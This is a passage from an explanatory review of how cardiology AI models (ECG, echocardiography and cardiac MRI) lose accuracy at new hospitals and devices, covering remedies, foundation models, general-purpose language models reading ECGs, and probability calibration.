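That fall in specificity came from a cut-off that did not suit the new population, as with the Mayo network in Russia. Outside testers do not always know a model's original cut-off. In *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, researchers tested another team's model without it and chose the cut-off that worked best on their own patients. The resulting sensitivity and specificity are somewhat optimistic, because a hospital that adopts a model has to set the cut-off before it knows which patients have the dysfunction.

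### Echocardiography models on new machines

An ultrasound image depends on the person holding the probe as well as the machine. If the probe sits slightly away from the tip of the heart, the left ventricle looks shorter than it is, which distorts the measured volumes and LVEF. Higher sound frequencies show finer detail but do not reach as deep. Each manufacturer's software also smooths the image differently. Ribs and lungs cast shadows that can hide part of the heart's wall.

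Tupu, Tudor and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* that models with high accuracy on CAMUS or EchoNet-Dynamic often do worse on a hospital's own scans. They attribute this to differences between manufacturers, probe settings and patients, and add that tests across several centres and manufacturers are still uncommon. Few studies therefore measure how much accuracy the same model loses in a new setting. For the 2025 model trained on 1.2 million videos, the mean LVEF error rose only from 4.2 points in its home health system to 4.5 points outside it. EchoCLIP, which was trained on more than a million videos and their written reports, had an error of 7.1 points on external data, but it was not trained specifically to measure LVEF, so the new setting may account for little of that error.

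A rise of only 0.3 points in the mean absolute error can conceal a consistent bias. If a model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a mean absolute error of 4.2 points, a machine that made every reading 2 points too low would raise that figure only to 4.5. With that machine, the model would place many patients with an LVEF of 41% or 42% below the 40% threshold. A hospital can detect such a bias by averaging the errors with their plus and minus signs, which the mean absolute error discards.

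### Cardiac MRI and the M&Ms challenge

The brightness of an MRI pixel has no fixed unit. It depends on the scanner, including its magnet, receiving coils and settings, so the same heart muscle can look dark grey on one machine and light grey on another. The 2020 Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Image Segmentation Challenge (M&Ms) aimed to measure how well models worked despite these differences.

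Entrants received labelled scans from 150 patients, half from Siemens scanners and half from Philips, plus 25 unlabelled scans from General Electric. The organisers held back scans from 200 more patients, 50 for each of those three vendors and 50 for Canon, whose scans were not in the training data.

Without special measures, a standard network could lose much of its accuracy on another vendor's scans. In *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI*, the winning team (Full, Isensee and colleagues, 2020) trained such a network on one vendor's scans and tested it on the other's. Trained on Siemens scans, it had an average Dice score of 0.87 on other Siemens scans and 0.85 on Philips scans. Trained on Philips scans, it scored 0.91 on Philips scans but only 0.63 on Siemens scans.

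For the challenge itself, the team trained on both vendors and changed the training recipe. Its final Dice scores were much more even:

| Structure | Siemens (labelled) | Philips (labelled) | General Electric (no labels) | Canon (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle's cavity | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Left ventricle's muscle | 0.857 | 0.876 | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| Right ventricle's cavity | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.882 |

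The muscle scores fell most, from 0.876 on Philips scans to 0.838 on Canon scans. All the General Electric scans came from one centre and all the Canon scans from another, so the results cannot separate the effect of the scanner from that of the hospital.

Ugurlu, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *The Impact of Domain Shift on Left and Right Ventricle Segmentation*, a later study of a single London hospital trust. They used 1,373 scans from four scanners to compare a change of scanner with a change of disease, and trained small models on 30 patients each. When the heart was fullest, the Dice score for the right ventricle was 0.888 on the scanner used for training and 0.790 on a different one. For the left ventricle it fell only from 0.944 to 0.937. Testing on patients with heart-muscle disease after training on healthy ones, or the reverse, had no statistically significant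 effect.

The standard deviation of the right-ventricle scores also rose from 0.057 to 0.214, so some outlines were very poor while others remained good. One model trained on scans from a Philips scanner averaged 0.68 on healthy patients from a Siemens scanner, while a model trained on those Siemens scans averaged 0.87 on the Philips scans. The M&Ms experiments showed the same asymmetry. Scanner brand does not fully explain the difference, because a model trained on scans from another Philips scanner in London transferred well to the Siemens machine.

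More recent CMR models outline the heart and also predict events. Yan and colleagues describe MAARS, which combines scar images with health records to predict lethal heart rhythms in people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Its AUROC was 0.89 at the hospital that developed it and 0.81 in another health system. Only 19 patients in the first group and 25 in the second had such an event, and the 95% intervals (0.79 to 0.94 and 0.69 to 0.93) overlap so much that the true drop in AUROC could be large or zero. Yan and colleagues also list a newer outlining network with a Dice score of 0.936 on ACDC, but its developers did not test it at an independent hospital.

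### Sex, age and ethnicity

Age made the most consistent difference in the ECG studies. Ozek and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.918 in patients under 60, 0.863 in those aged 60 to 75, and 0.850 in those over 75. Among patients without a low LVEF, the same cut-off wrongly flagged about 11% of the under-60s and 28% of the over-75s. Carter and colleagues found that the software performed best in people aged 50 to 59, missed more cases in patients under 40, and raised more false alarms in the oldest patients. The researchers suggest that other illnesses may mask the signs of a low LVEF at both ends of the age range, but say the cause is uncertain.

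Neither study found an important difference between the sexes. Ozek and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.873 for men and 0.879 for women.

The results for ethnicity are less consistent. Carter and colleagues found no significant difference by race in a group that included 716 American Indian or Alaska Native patients. In Ozek and colleagues' test, the AUROC was 0.849 for non-Hispanic White patients, 0.918 for Black patients and 0.917 for Hispanic patients. The model did worse in older patients and at certain sites, so the White group may have scored lower because it was older or came mostly from those sites, rather than because the heart's signal differs between ethnic groups. The model found all seven cases of low LVEF among Asian patients, but with so few cases, that result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 59%.

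Heart conditions that alter the ECG can also reduce accuracy. Bollmann and colleagues cite an independent comparison in which models for low LVEF did worse in patients with atrial fibrillation or an abnormally wide main spike. Both are common in heart failure, so the models do worse for many of the people doctors most want to identify.

Tupu and colleagues cite evidence that chest X-ray models missed disease more often in under-served groups, and they ask developers of heart-ultrasound models to report results by sex, age, ethnicity and body build. Researchers who compare Dice scores between men and women should also compare the distance in millimetres between the model's outlines and the expert's. Women's hearts are smaller on average, and the same outline error lowers the Dice score more for a smaller structure, so a model could have a lower average score for women even if its outlines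 were equally close to the expert's.

### Harder patients or a worse model?

Some patients are harder to tell apart than others, so a lower score at a new hospital does not prove that the model works worse there. Ozek and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.878 across all external patients, but 0.817 among those with heart failure and 0.788 among those with cardiomyopathy. A heart-failure clinic could therefore get an AUROC 0.06 lower than a general hospital with the same machines and model.

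Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose a way to separate the two explanations. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. An autoencoder trained only on the development patients reconstructs data from similar patients more accurately than data from unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction error measures how unusual a patient is. The researchers then give more weight to external patients who resemble the development group and score the prediction model again.

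Suppose a model's average error is 0.02 for robust patients and 0.06 for frail ones. If 75% of the development patients are robust, the overall error is 0.03. At a new hospital where only 25% are robust, the overall error is 0.05. Counting each robust patient there three times and each frail patient a third of a time restores the original mix, and the error returns to 0.03. The different mix of patients therefore explains the whole gap. If the error had stayed at 0.05 after weighting, the gap would have had another cause.

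They tested the method on 10,693 patients from the five Dutch hospitals, each time training on four hospitals and testing on the fifth. The model was a logistic regression, a simple formula based on patient data, rather than a deep-learning network. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). At four hospitals, the error was higher than in the internal test. After weighting, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of them but persisted at the hospital with the low death rate. Weighting can align only recorded details, so it cannot correct for differences in care or for unrecorded risks.

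Whether the mix of patients explains a model's poor score matters less to the hospital than to the developers, because the hospital's doctors have to treat those patients either way. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore do not adjust for the mix, and report the error separately for familiar and unfamiliar patients. The error was markedly higher for unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals, and at three of them these patients made up a substantial share of the total. A hospital with only a few unfamiliar patients could use the model for everyone else, provided it can reliably identify the unfamiliar ones.

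### How much accuracy the remedies recover

Apart from pretraining on broader data, the simplest remedy is data augmentation, which means randomly changing each training example in ways that should not alter the right answer. The program might rotate or stretch a scan, add noise or change its brightness to keep the network from depending on one scanner's style.

Full and colleagues tested augmentation in the harder direction, training on Philips images and testing on Siemens images. The Dice score was 0.16 without augmentation and 0.61 with ordinary rotation, scaling and flipping. Stronger augmentation helped only when the team also switched to batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using averages over batches of images instead of each image's own average. Across both directions, the two changes together raised the average score from 0.74 to 0.86, more than three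 quarters of the way to the 0.89 reached when training and testing on the same vendor. Ozek and colleagues got a smaller benefit on ECGs, where augmentation raised the external AUROC from 0.870 to 0.878.

Labelled scans from the new machine helped even more. When Full and colleagues added Siemens scans to the Philips training set, accuracy on Siemens scans stopped improving after about 15 patients, by which point the gap had closed. Further training at the outside hospital did not close the gap for the aortic dissection model, whose AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.74 but stayed far below the original 0.86.

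Domain-adversarial training tries to remove the scanner's signature from the network itself. Scannell, Chiribiri and Veta (2020), in *Domain-Adversarial Learning*, trained a second network, the discriminator, to identify the vendor from the outlining network's internal values. Each round has three steps. The program adjusts the outlining network to reduce its outlining error, then adjusts the discriminator to reduce its error in naming the vendor. Finally, it adjusts the outlining network again, this time to increase the discriminator's error:

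θ ← θ + α × λ × ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a weight in the outlining network, L is the discriminator's error, λ is the step size and α sets the strength of the step. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the first plus. If the method succeeds, the discriminator does no better than chance at identifying the vendor from the internal values. The second and third steps need no outlines, so the team could also use the unlabelled General Electric scans.

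On Canon scans, which the team had not used in training, the method raised the Dice score from 0.68 to 0.89 for the left ventricle's cavity and from 0.70 to 0.86 for the right ventricle, but this comparison included only ten Canon patients. The left ventricle score also rose on Siemens scans, from 0.85 to 0.90, so part of the benefit was unrelated to unfamiliar scanners. In the final M&Ms test, the method scored 0.88 for the left ventricle on Canon scans, below the 0.91 that Full and colleagues reached with augmentation and batch normalisation. Scannell and colleagues add that the training is unstable and needs a lot of tuning. As with CLEF-Small, there is also a risk that hiding the scanner can hide signs of disease if one scanner has recorded sicker patients.

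Image harmonisation changes the scan rather than the model. *Disentangling A Single MR Modality* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to split each image into a map of the anatomy and two numbers that describe its contrast. The network converts a scan by combining its anatomy map with another site's contrast numbers. The team converted M&Ms scans to the style of the training site where the outlining model did best. Dice scores at both unseen sites improved significantly for every structure except the right ventricle at one of them, but stayed below those at the training sites. Conversion can also alter the anatomy. In the paper's brain scans, it introduced errors in the fluid-filled spaces.

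The equivalent for ECGs is to clean every recording in the same way. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes a procedure that removes artefacts, slow drift and unwanted frequencies. It raised the AUROC from 0.741 to 0.992 on one dataset and from 0.813 to 0.988 on the UK Biobank, but made little difference on datasets whose frequencies already matched the training data. Because cleaning changes only the recordings, most of the original loss in performance on the first two datasets must have come from the recordings rather than the patients.

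Training on several hospitals' data from the start would avoid some of these repairs, but privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing records. Federated learning trains a shared network while the records stay at each hospital. A central server sends the same network to every hospital, each hospital trains it for a while on its own patients, and the server averages the new weights and repeats the cycle. Hospitals with more patients usually count for more in the average. If a weight comes back as 0.8 from a hospital with 300 patients and 0.4 from one with 100, the new value is 0.7.

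Tupu and colleagues recommend federated learning as a practical way to train on varied data. It aims to come close to the accuracy of training on pooled data, so experiments with pooled data suggest how much accuracy it could recover. With the number of patients fixed at 30, Ugurlu and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing healthy patients from three scanners. A larger model, trained on 1,064 patients from those scanners, matched the best single-scanner models on their own scanners and also did well on a fourth. Federated learning may fall short of this if the hospitals' data differ so much that training at each one moves the model's weights in a different direction. It also doesn't stop a model from learning a shortcut that is present in every hospital's data.

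## Do large pretrained models transfer better?

Recent tests only partly support developers' hope that a foundation model, pretrained on recordings from many machines and patients, will handle distribution shift better. The best new models are more accurate on outside data than older ones, but some large pretrained models did no better than chance on recordings from a new device. In one study, pretraining on data from more hospitals made transfer worse.

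### How to train a model without labels

The three main methods all train an encoder, the part of a network that turns a recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. They differ in the task that supplies the error score.

Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to recordings that belong together. The program takes two ECGs from each of many patients and computes an embedding for every ECG. It then measures how similar each embedding is to the other one from the same patient and to those from other patients. The error score for one ECG is

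error = −log [e^(s/τ) ÷ Σ e^(sⱼ/τ)]

Here s is the similarity to the same patient's other ECG, and the sum covers that ECG and all the other patients' ECGs. The constant τ sets how much the closest matches dominate the sum. Suppose τ is 0.5 and an ECG has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and of 0.4 and 0.1 to two other patients' ECGs. The fraction is then 0.64 and the error is 0.45. If the similarity to the partner were only 0.4, the error would be 0.94. For echocardiograms, the pair is often a video and its written report, and a second encoder processes the text.

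Masked reconstruction trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a recording. The program cuts an ECG or video into patches and gives the encoder only some of them. A second network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to estimate the hidden voltages or pixels. The error score is the average squared difference between the estimates and the real values. If two hidden voltages are 0.2 and 1.0 and the estimates are 0.3 and 0.7, the error is 0.05. Developers discard the decoder after this training.

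Reconstruction has a drawback in ultrasound, where overlapping echoes cover the image in a random grain called speckle. The grain has nothing to do with anatomy, but the network has to reproduce it to get a low error. Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues (2026), in *EchoJEPA*, avoid this by predicting embeddings instead of pixels. Their encoder processes the visible patches of a video, and a predictor network uses the result to estimate the embeddings of the hidden patches. A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, computes the real embeddings of those patches, and the error score is the absolute difference between the two. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor directly, while the target encoder follows slowly:

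target weight ← m × target weight + (1 − m) × encoder weight

With m at 0.99, a target weight of 0.50 and an encoder weight of 0.60 give a new target weight of 0.501. If training adjusted both encoders directly, they could reduce the error to zero by giving every patch the same embedding, which would make the embeddings useless. The speckle in the hidden patches can't be predicted from the visible ones, so training favours predictable features, such as the position and movement of the heart's walls.

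Developers adapt a pretrained model to a task either by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting all the weights on labelled examples, or by freezing the encoder and training only a small final network, called a probe.

### Why broader pretraining might help, and how it can backfire

A large network trained from scratch on one hospital's labels can learn any feature that predicts the label there. A probe has far fewer weights and can use only the features that the encoder supplies. If the encoder was trained on recordings from many machines, those features may change less when the machine changes.

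Pretraining does not automatically stop a model from encoding differences between ECG machines, and contrastive learning can make it encode them more strongly. Two ECGs from one patient usually come from the same hospital. If the other ECGs in the batch come from elsewhere, the encoder can match the pair by traces of the equipment instead of features of the heart.

*Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025) reports strong signs of this shortcut. The team, led from Imperial College London, pretrained encoders on 5.2 million ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai. They then trained probes to predict age and sex, which every dataset records. When they trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, the encoder pretrained on all four sources did best, with an average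 AUROC of 0.955 for sex, compared with 0.942 for the best encoders pretrained on a single source.

The type of patient also mattered. Pretraining on 127,041 Boston hospital patients gave better results than pretraining on 424,577 Brazilian patients, who were generally healthier. The Boston patients also had about nine ECGs each, compared with fewer than three in Brazil, so the encoder trained on more varied signals from each person.

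The result changed when the researchers trained the probe only on data from Boston and tested it on data from elsewhere. With the encoder pretrained on all four sources, the AUROC for sex was 0.598 in Brazil and 0.652 in Shanghai. The average error for age in Brazil was 24 years, which is probably worse than guessing the average age for everyone. The embeddings clustered by source, apparently because of differences in recording equipment rather than in patients.

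The researchers then changed the pretraining so that each batch came from a single source, which meant the source could no longer help tell patients apart. The AUROC rose to 0.927 in Brazil and 0.935 in Shanghai, and the age errors fell to 7.9 and 7.2 years. This is a large gain from a simple change, but it is in predicting age and sex, not disease. The pretraining data also included unlabelled ECGs from Brazil and Shanghai, so these results do not show how well the encoder would perform at a hospital that contributed no pretraining data.

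### From twelve leads to one

Smartwatches, handheld recorders and adhesive patches usually record one or two leads. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models built for 12-lead ECGs work on such recordings. They fine-tuned seven published foundation models on PTB-XL and ran them, without further training, on recordings from a handheld device and a patch. The models had to identify normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation in both sets of recordings, as well as atrial flutter and two kinds of early beat in the patch recordings. Six of the seven accept only a full set of leads, so the researchers put the single lead in one slot and filled the others with zeros.

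The team also built its own model, RELAY, which represents an ECG as short segments, each linked to others in the same lead and to simultaneous segments in other leads. A missing lead means fewer segments. The team pretrained RELAY on 9.2 million ECGs. For each recording, they kept a random number of leads, hid some of the segments and trained the model to predict which group of similar segments each hidden one belonged to.

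| Model | Pretraining | AUROC, handheld device | AUROC, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELAY | Masked prediction | 0.876 | 0.815 |
| ECG-JEPA | Prediction in feature space | 0.808 | 0.704 |
| ECGFounder | Training on labels | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| MERL | Contrastive | 0.635 | 0.481 |
| HuBERT-ECG | Masked prediction | 0.612 | 0.572 |
| ECG-CPC | Contrastive | 0.594 | 0.566 |
| ST-MEM | Masked reconstruction | 0.499 | 0.671 |
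| ECGFM-KED | Contrastive | 0.413 | 0.493 |

Tests on 12-lead ECGs predicted these differences poorly. Across 24 such benchmarks, the seven older models had average AUROCs between 0.860 and 0.897. ECG-CPC had the highest average of the seven but reached only 0.594 on the handheld device. The pretraining method does not explain the ranking, since RELAY and HuBERT-ECG use similar ones. Size does not explain it either, since RELAY has 7 million weights and HuBERT-ECG has 97 million.

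Much of the difference comes from how a model handles missing leads. In a matched experiment on hospital ECGs with leads removed, a version of RELAY that filled the missing leads with zeros in both pretraining and testing had an AUROC 0.056 to 0.064 lower than a version that left them out. The patch posed a further problem because its lead matches none of the standard twelve, so the researchers had to try it in every slot. The table gives averages, but ST-MEM's AUROC ranged from 0.500 to 0.820 depending on the slot.

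RELAY also lost less accuracy than the older models on a wider range of tasks, including assessing heart structure and predicting future outcomes. When the researchers kept only one randomly chosen lead of each hospital ECG, RELAY's average AUROC fell by 0.130, compared with 0.199 for the least affected older model. These simulated recordings do not include a device's noise or unusual electrode positions.

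Models with a good AUROC were still not ready to use. The researchers chose a cut-off for atrial fibrillation that gave 90% specificity on 12-lead ECGs and applied it to the handheld recordings. Four of the older models then flagged almost every recording, and the other three found at most 11% of the cases. RELAY found 98.7% of the cases, but its specificity was only 41.4%, so it wrongly flagged more than half of the recordings without atrial fibrillation.

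The comparison does not show how well the older models would do if someone adapted them to a single lead. When the researchers set the cut-offs on single leads taken from hospital ECGs, the average of sensitivity and specificity for atrial fibrillation on the handheld device was 79.9% for ECG-JEPA and 73.7% for RELAY. In a 2021 contest that Coppola and colleagues cite, entrants knew in advance which leads they would get, and scores changed by less than 2% between 12 leads and two. A manufacturer that knows which leads its device records can therefore avoid much of the loss, but a hospital that runs a 12-lead model on recordings from whatever devices its patients use cannot.

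### Echocardiography: EchoJEPA and EchoDino

Developers usually compare new echocardiography models with PanEcho and EchoPrime. PanEcho, the 2025 model discussed in earlier sections, was trained on 1.2 million labelled videos. EchoPrime was trained with contrastive learning on 12 million videos and their reports.

EchoJEPA provides the clearest evidence that the pretraining method matters in ultrasound. Munim and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same 525,000 public videos. The network trained to predict embeddings had a mean LVEF error of 5.97 points, compared with 8.15 for the one trained to reconstruct pixels. A larger version, pretrained on 18 million private videos, did better still.

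In *EchoDino*, Cheng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) instead started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and continued training it on 3.7 million frames from children's echocardiograms. Their method is related to EchoJEPA's. An encoder learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, both for hidden patches and for different crops of the same image.

The table shows the mean LVEF errors from both papers. EchoJEPA's figures are for the larger version.

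| Test patients | New model | PanEcho | EchoPrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, developers' own network | EchoJEPA: 4.26 | 5.43 | 5.33 |
| Chicago, with probes trained in Toronto | EchoJEPA: 5.44 | 6.52 | 6.71 |
| Stanford adults | EchoJEPA: 3.97 | 5.10 | 4.87 |
| Stanford children | EchoJEPA: 3.88 | 5.34 | 4.53 |
| Texas Children's Hospital, developers' own | EchoDino: 5.65 | 7.40 | 9.11 |
| Stanford adults | EchoDino: 4.67 | 5.19 | 5.29 |
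| Stanford children | EchoDino: 4.56 | 4.87 | 4.80 |

EchoJEPA has the lowest error in every row, but only the Chicago row tests a finished model at a new hospital. In the other rows, the researchers trained each probe on patients from the same source as the test patients. Between Toronto and Chicago, the error rose by 1.2 points for EchoJEPA, 1.1 for PanEcho and 1.4 for EchoPrime. These increases are similar, so EchoJEPA was more accurate in Chicago because it was already more accurate in Toronto.

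EchoJEPA did hold up well in two other tests. When Munim and colleagues darkened the deeper parts of the Stanford images or added artificial shadows, the LVEF error rose by an average of 2.3% for EchoJEPA, 3.7% for PanEcho and 16.8% for EchoPrime. With probes trained only on adults, EchoJEPA's error in children was 4.32 points, lower than the errors of the other two models even after their probes were retrained on children. However, hospitals cannot use this version because the developers have released only models trained on the public videos. The public model in their paper had higher LVEF errors than PanEcho and EchoPrime at all three adult sites.

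EchoDino's results show how much testing at the developers' own hospital can overstate a model's advantage. Its lead over PanEcho was 1.8 points there but only 0.5 and 0.3 points on the Stanford datasets. Much of even that smaller lead comes from a separate step that selects the video frames with the most movement. With evenly spaced frames, which the other models used, EchoDino's error was 5.04 in Stanford adults and 4.80 in children, the latter equal to EchoPrime's.

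The other large margins also come from the home hospital. EchoDino named the view correctly in 88.9% of frames, compared with 60.9% for PanEcho and 27.4% for EchoPrime. It detected structural heart disease with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.811 for PanEcho, but its pretraining data included the test patients' studies, without labels. The results for outlining adult hearts are better evidence of transfer, because all the echocardiograms in EchoDino's pretraining were from children. Its Dice score for the left ventricle was 0.932 on the French CAMUS dataset and 0.910 on Stanford's, compared with 0.919 and 0.887 for PanEcho.

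A comparison model's score also depends on who adapts it. EchoPrime's error in Stanford children was 4.53 points in Munim and colleagues' test and 4.80 in Cheng and colleagues'. Both teams used the same encoder, but each trained its own final network on top of it. The 0.27-point difference is about as large as EchoDino's lead over EchoPrime on those children.

### EchoAlign's 18 outside centres

*EchoAlign* (Aly, Taratynova and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison. Its model uses contrastive learning on videos and reports. Earlier versions of this method paired each video with the full report, even though the report describes the whole heart and the video shows only part of it. A model trained this way may link a valve fault to something incidental, such as the scanner settings, in a video that does not show the valve. To correct this, the team tabulated which of 12 heart structures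 are visible in each of 66 views, and trained the model to match each structure only with its own part of the report.

EchoAlign was pretrained on 60,782 studies from 150 centres and tested on 11,797 studies from 18 others, as well as on public data. For a fair comparison, every model's encoder was frozen and the same simple probe was trained on each. Across 68 yes-or-no questions, the average AUROC was 0.890 for EchoAlign, 0.880 for EchoPrime and 0.856 for PanEcho. EchoAlign had the highest AUROC on 32 of them. EchoPrime was better at detecting aortic stenosis and had a lower LVEF error at the 18 centres.

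EchoAlign's lead over EchoPrime came from those 18 centres. On MIMIC-IV-Echo, a public dataset from Boston, the difference could have been due to chance. The same was true on CardioBench, a collection of smaller public echocardiography datasets that several of EchoAlign's developers assembled in 2025. Some of these datasets are too small to tell good models apart, and in one test set only four of the 56 patients have the disease.

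iCardio.ai, a company that employs three of the paper's authors, supplied the data from the 18 centres. The pretraining data included nothing from these centres, so this is an external test, but their studies and reports may resemble the training data more than another hospital's would.

The stronger result comes from comparing the training methods on the same data. When the team trained EchoAlign and its own copy of EchoPrime's method on the same 30,000 studies, EchoAlign had an average AUROC of 0.869 and the copy had 0.803. The copy was not exact, and the two methods used different amounts of computing, but the gap is much larger than the 0.010 between the finished models. The finished EchoPrime had been pretrained on about 4.5 times as many studies as EchoAlign, which probably made up for most of the difference in method.

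An average over many centres can also hide a centre where the model fails. If a model had an AUROC of 0.90 at 17 centres and 0.70 at an 18th, its average would still be 0.889. Aly and colleagues also report results by centre, so readers can check for this. A hospital that wants to use the model still needs to test it on its own patients.

### Can general-purpose language models read heart recordings?

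Multimodal language models such as GPT and Gemini accept images as well as text, so a doctor can upload a picture of an ECG and ask for a diagnosis. These models train on far broader data than any cardiology model, but they read ECGs poorly in the published tests.

*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven pretrained models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B. The study is unrelated to the echocardiography collection of the same name. Its benchmark has 2,263 questions in 13 tasks, based on records from a Shanghai hospital. For open questions, the score combines the share of required points in the answer with a rating of the answer's overall quality, on a scale from 0 to 100.

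The models summarised test reports well, with an average score of 86.4. They were weakest at reading ECG images, with an average of 17.25 and a best score of 20.15. The two parts of the ECG score were similar, so the answers contained only about one in six of the findings the cardiologists had listed. Scores for reading other heart images, mainly CT scans of the coronary arteries, ranged from 35.2 to 51.7.

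The best model's score of 20 does not mean that it diagnosed 20% of the ECGs correctly, and the study gives no score for cardiologists on the same questions. Each model had one attempt and no tools. On multiple-choice questions about medical ethics, the models averaged 17.3%, below the 20% expected from guessing, and Li and colleagues say that errors in the benchmark's answer key could be one reason.

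In *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested where models go wrong when reading ECGs. Using more than 6,400 examples from PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG, they first asked whether an ECG showed a particular diagnosis. The correct answer was yes for about half of the examples, so guessing would score about 50%. On the PTB-XL examples, GPT-5.2 was right 67.7% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 63.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.7%. Language models built for ECGs did better, with the best version of ECG-R1 reaching 85.9%, but its developers had trained it on data from the same two sources.

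The benchmark then tests the model on the evidence for the diagnosis. For a block in the left branch of the heart's wiring, one criterion is a widened main spike. The model has to choose this criterion, decide whether the ECG meets it, identify where the spike appears and how long it lasts, and say whether the evidence so far is enough. It repeats these steps for the next criterion. No model completed more than 7% of these chains of steps without a mistake.

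That figure understates the models' accuracy at each step, since a model that answered each of 12 questions correctly 80% of the time would complete only 7% of the chains. Errors were also more common at some steps than others. Most models chose the right criterion but then failed to find or locate it in the ECG. When the researchers supplied all the correct findings, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 85.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 92.0%. The main weakness is therefore in reading the trace rather than in medical knowledge.

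ECG-R1's accuracy instead fell to 22.6% when it received the correct findings, because it kept choosing the answer that more findings were needed. With that option removed, it was right about 90% of the time. A small change in question format can therefore turn a high score into a low one. The benchmark also leaves out noisy and borderline ECGs, so all the models could be less accurate in a clinic.

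One way to combine the two kinds of model is to pass the ECG through a specialised encoder first. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) describes a system that turns each recording into 111 units, which a language model can process alongside text. The language model then works from the signal instead of a picture of it.

Published tests of general-purpose models often don't cover the latest versions. The LEAP-LLM paper appeared in November 2026, but its comparison models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification* (June 2026) used GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest models in Li and colleagues' study date from May 2026. Newer versions did somewhat better in Oh and colleagues' test, where Gemini 3 Flash answered 63.7% of the opening questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 58.5%. The low scores may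 therefore not apply to the latest models, but anyone relying on one to read ECGs would need to test it first.

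## Can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

Testing a model on local patients shows how often it is wrong, but not which of its next answers will be wrong. Most models also return a probability, and if these probabilities are accurate, a doctor can act on a 95% and double-check a 55%. But a model that ranks patients well can still return probabilities that are far too high. A hospital can often correct them with a short formula and some labelled cases of its own. It is harder to recognise the individual patients for whom a model is unreliable, especially if their disease was missing from the training data.

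### Right order, wrong probabilities

A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% have the disease. The AUROC does not measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Ozek and colleagues' model for an LVEF of 40% or less had an external AUROC of 0.88, but its average stated probability was 28.4% in a group where only 8.72% had a low LVEF.

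The error came from a deliberate training step. Patients with a low LVEF were scarce, so the team repeated their ECGs and gave extra weight to errors on them. This makes the disease look more common than it is. If 10 of 100 patients have a disease, the odds are 10 to 90. Counting each sick patient nine times makes the odds 90 to 90, and a network trained this way gives an average patient a probability near 50%. Everyone's predicted odds are then about nine times too high, but the ranking of patients by risk need not change.

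In Ozek and colleagues' test, the model's stated odds were about 7.5 times too high. The model flags anyone who scores at least 0.45, but a patient at that cut-off had a real probability of about 10%. The flag is still useful, but a doctor who saw 45% would greatly overestimate the risk.

### How to measure calibration

The Brier score, the error measure in the Dutch study of valve replacements, has this formula:

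Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of patients, pᵢ is the probability for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if that patient has the disease and 0 if not. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares groups instead of individuals. The researcher sorts patients into groups with similar probabilities and averages the gaps between the stated and observed rates:

ECE = Σ (n_g/N) × |observed rate in group g − average probability in group g|

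where n_g is the number of patients in group g.

Suppose a model gives five patients a 0.2 probability of disease and another five a probability of 0.8. One patient in the lower group and three in the upper group have the disease. In the lower group, the squared error is 0.64 for the sick patient and 0.04 for each of the four healthy ones, for a total of 0.80. In the upper group, it is 0.04 for each of the three sick patients and 0.64 for each of the two healthy ones, for a total of 1.40. The Brier score is therefore 2.20/10, or 0.22. The observed disease rate matches the prediction in the lower group, but is 0.6 in the upper group, 0.2 below the prediction. Since the upper group holds half the patients, the ECE is 0.10. Replacing every 0.8 with 0.6 would reduce the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20, and leave the AUROC at 0.71.

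An ECE of 0 does not make a model useful. A model that gave all ten patients a probability of 0.4 would also have an ECE of 0, though it could not tell any of them apart. Its Brier score would be 0.24, which is p × (1 − p) for a prevalence p of 0.4. The Brier skill measures the improvement over this baseline:

Brier skill = 1 − Brier score ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

When a disease is rare, a Brier score means little without a baseline, the score from giving every patient a probability equal to the disease's prevalence. *Development and validation of deep learning ECG-based prediction of myocardial infarction* reports a score of 0.008, where 0 is perfect, for heart attacks that lack the classic ECG sign. Only 0.9% of the patients had such a heart attack, so giving everyone a probability of 0.9% would have scored 0.009. Ozek and colleagues' uncorrected model scored 0.121 against a baseline of 0.080,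 so its probabilities were less accurate than giving everyone a probability of 8.72%.

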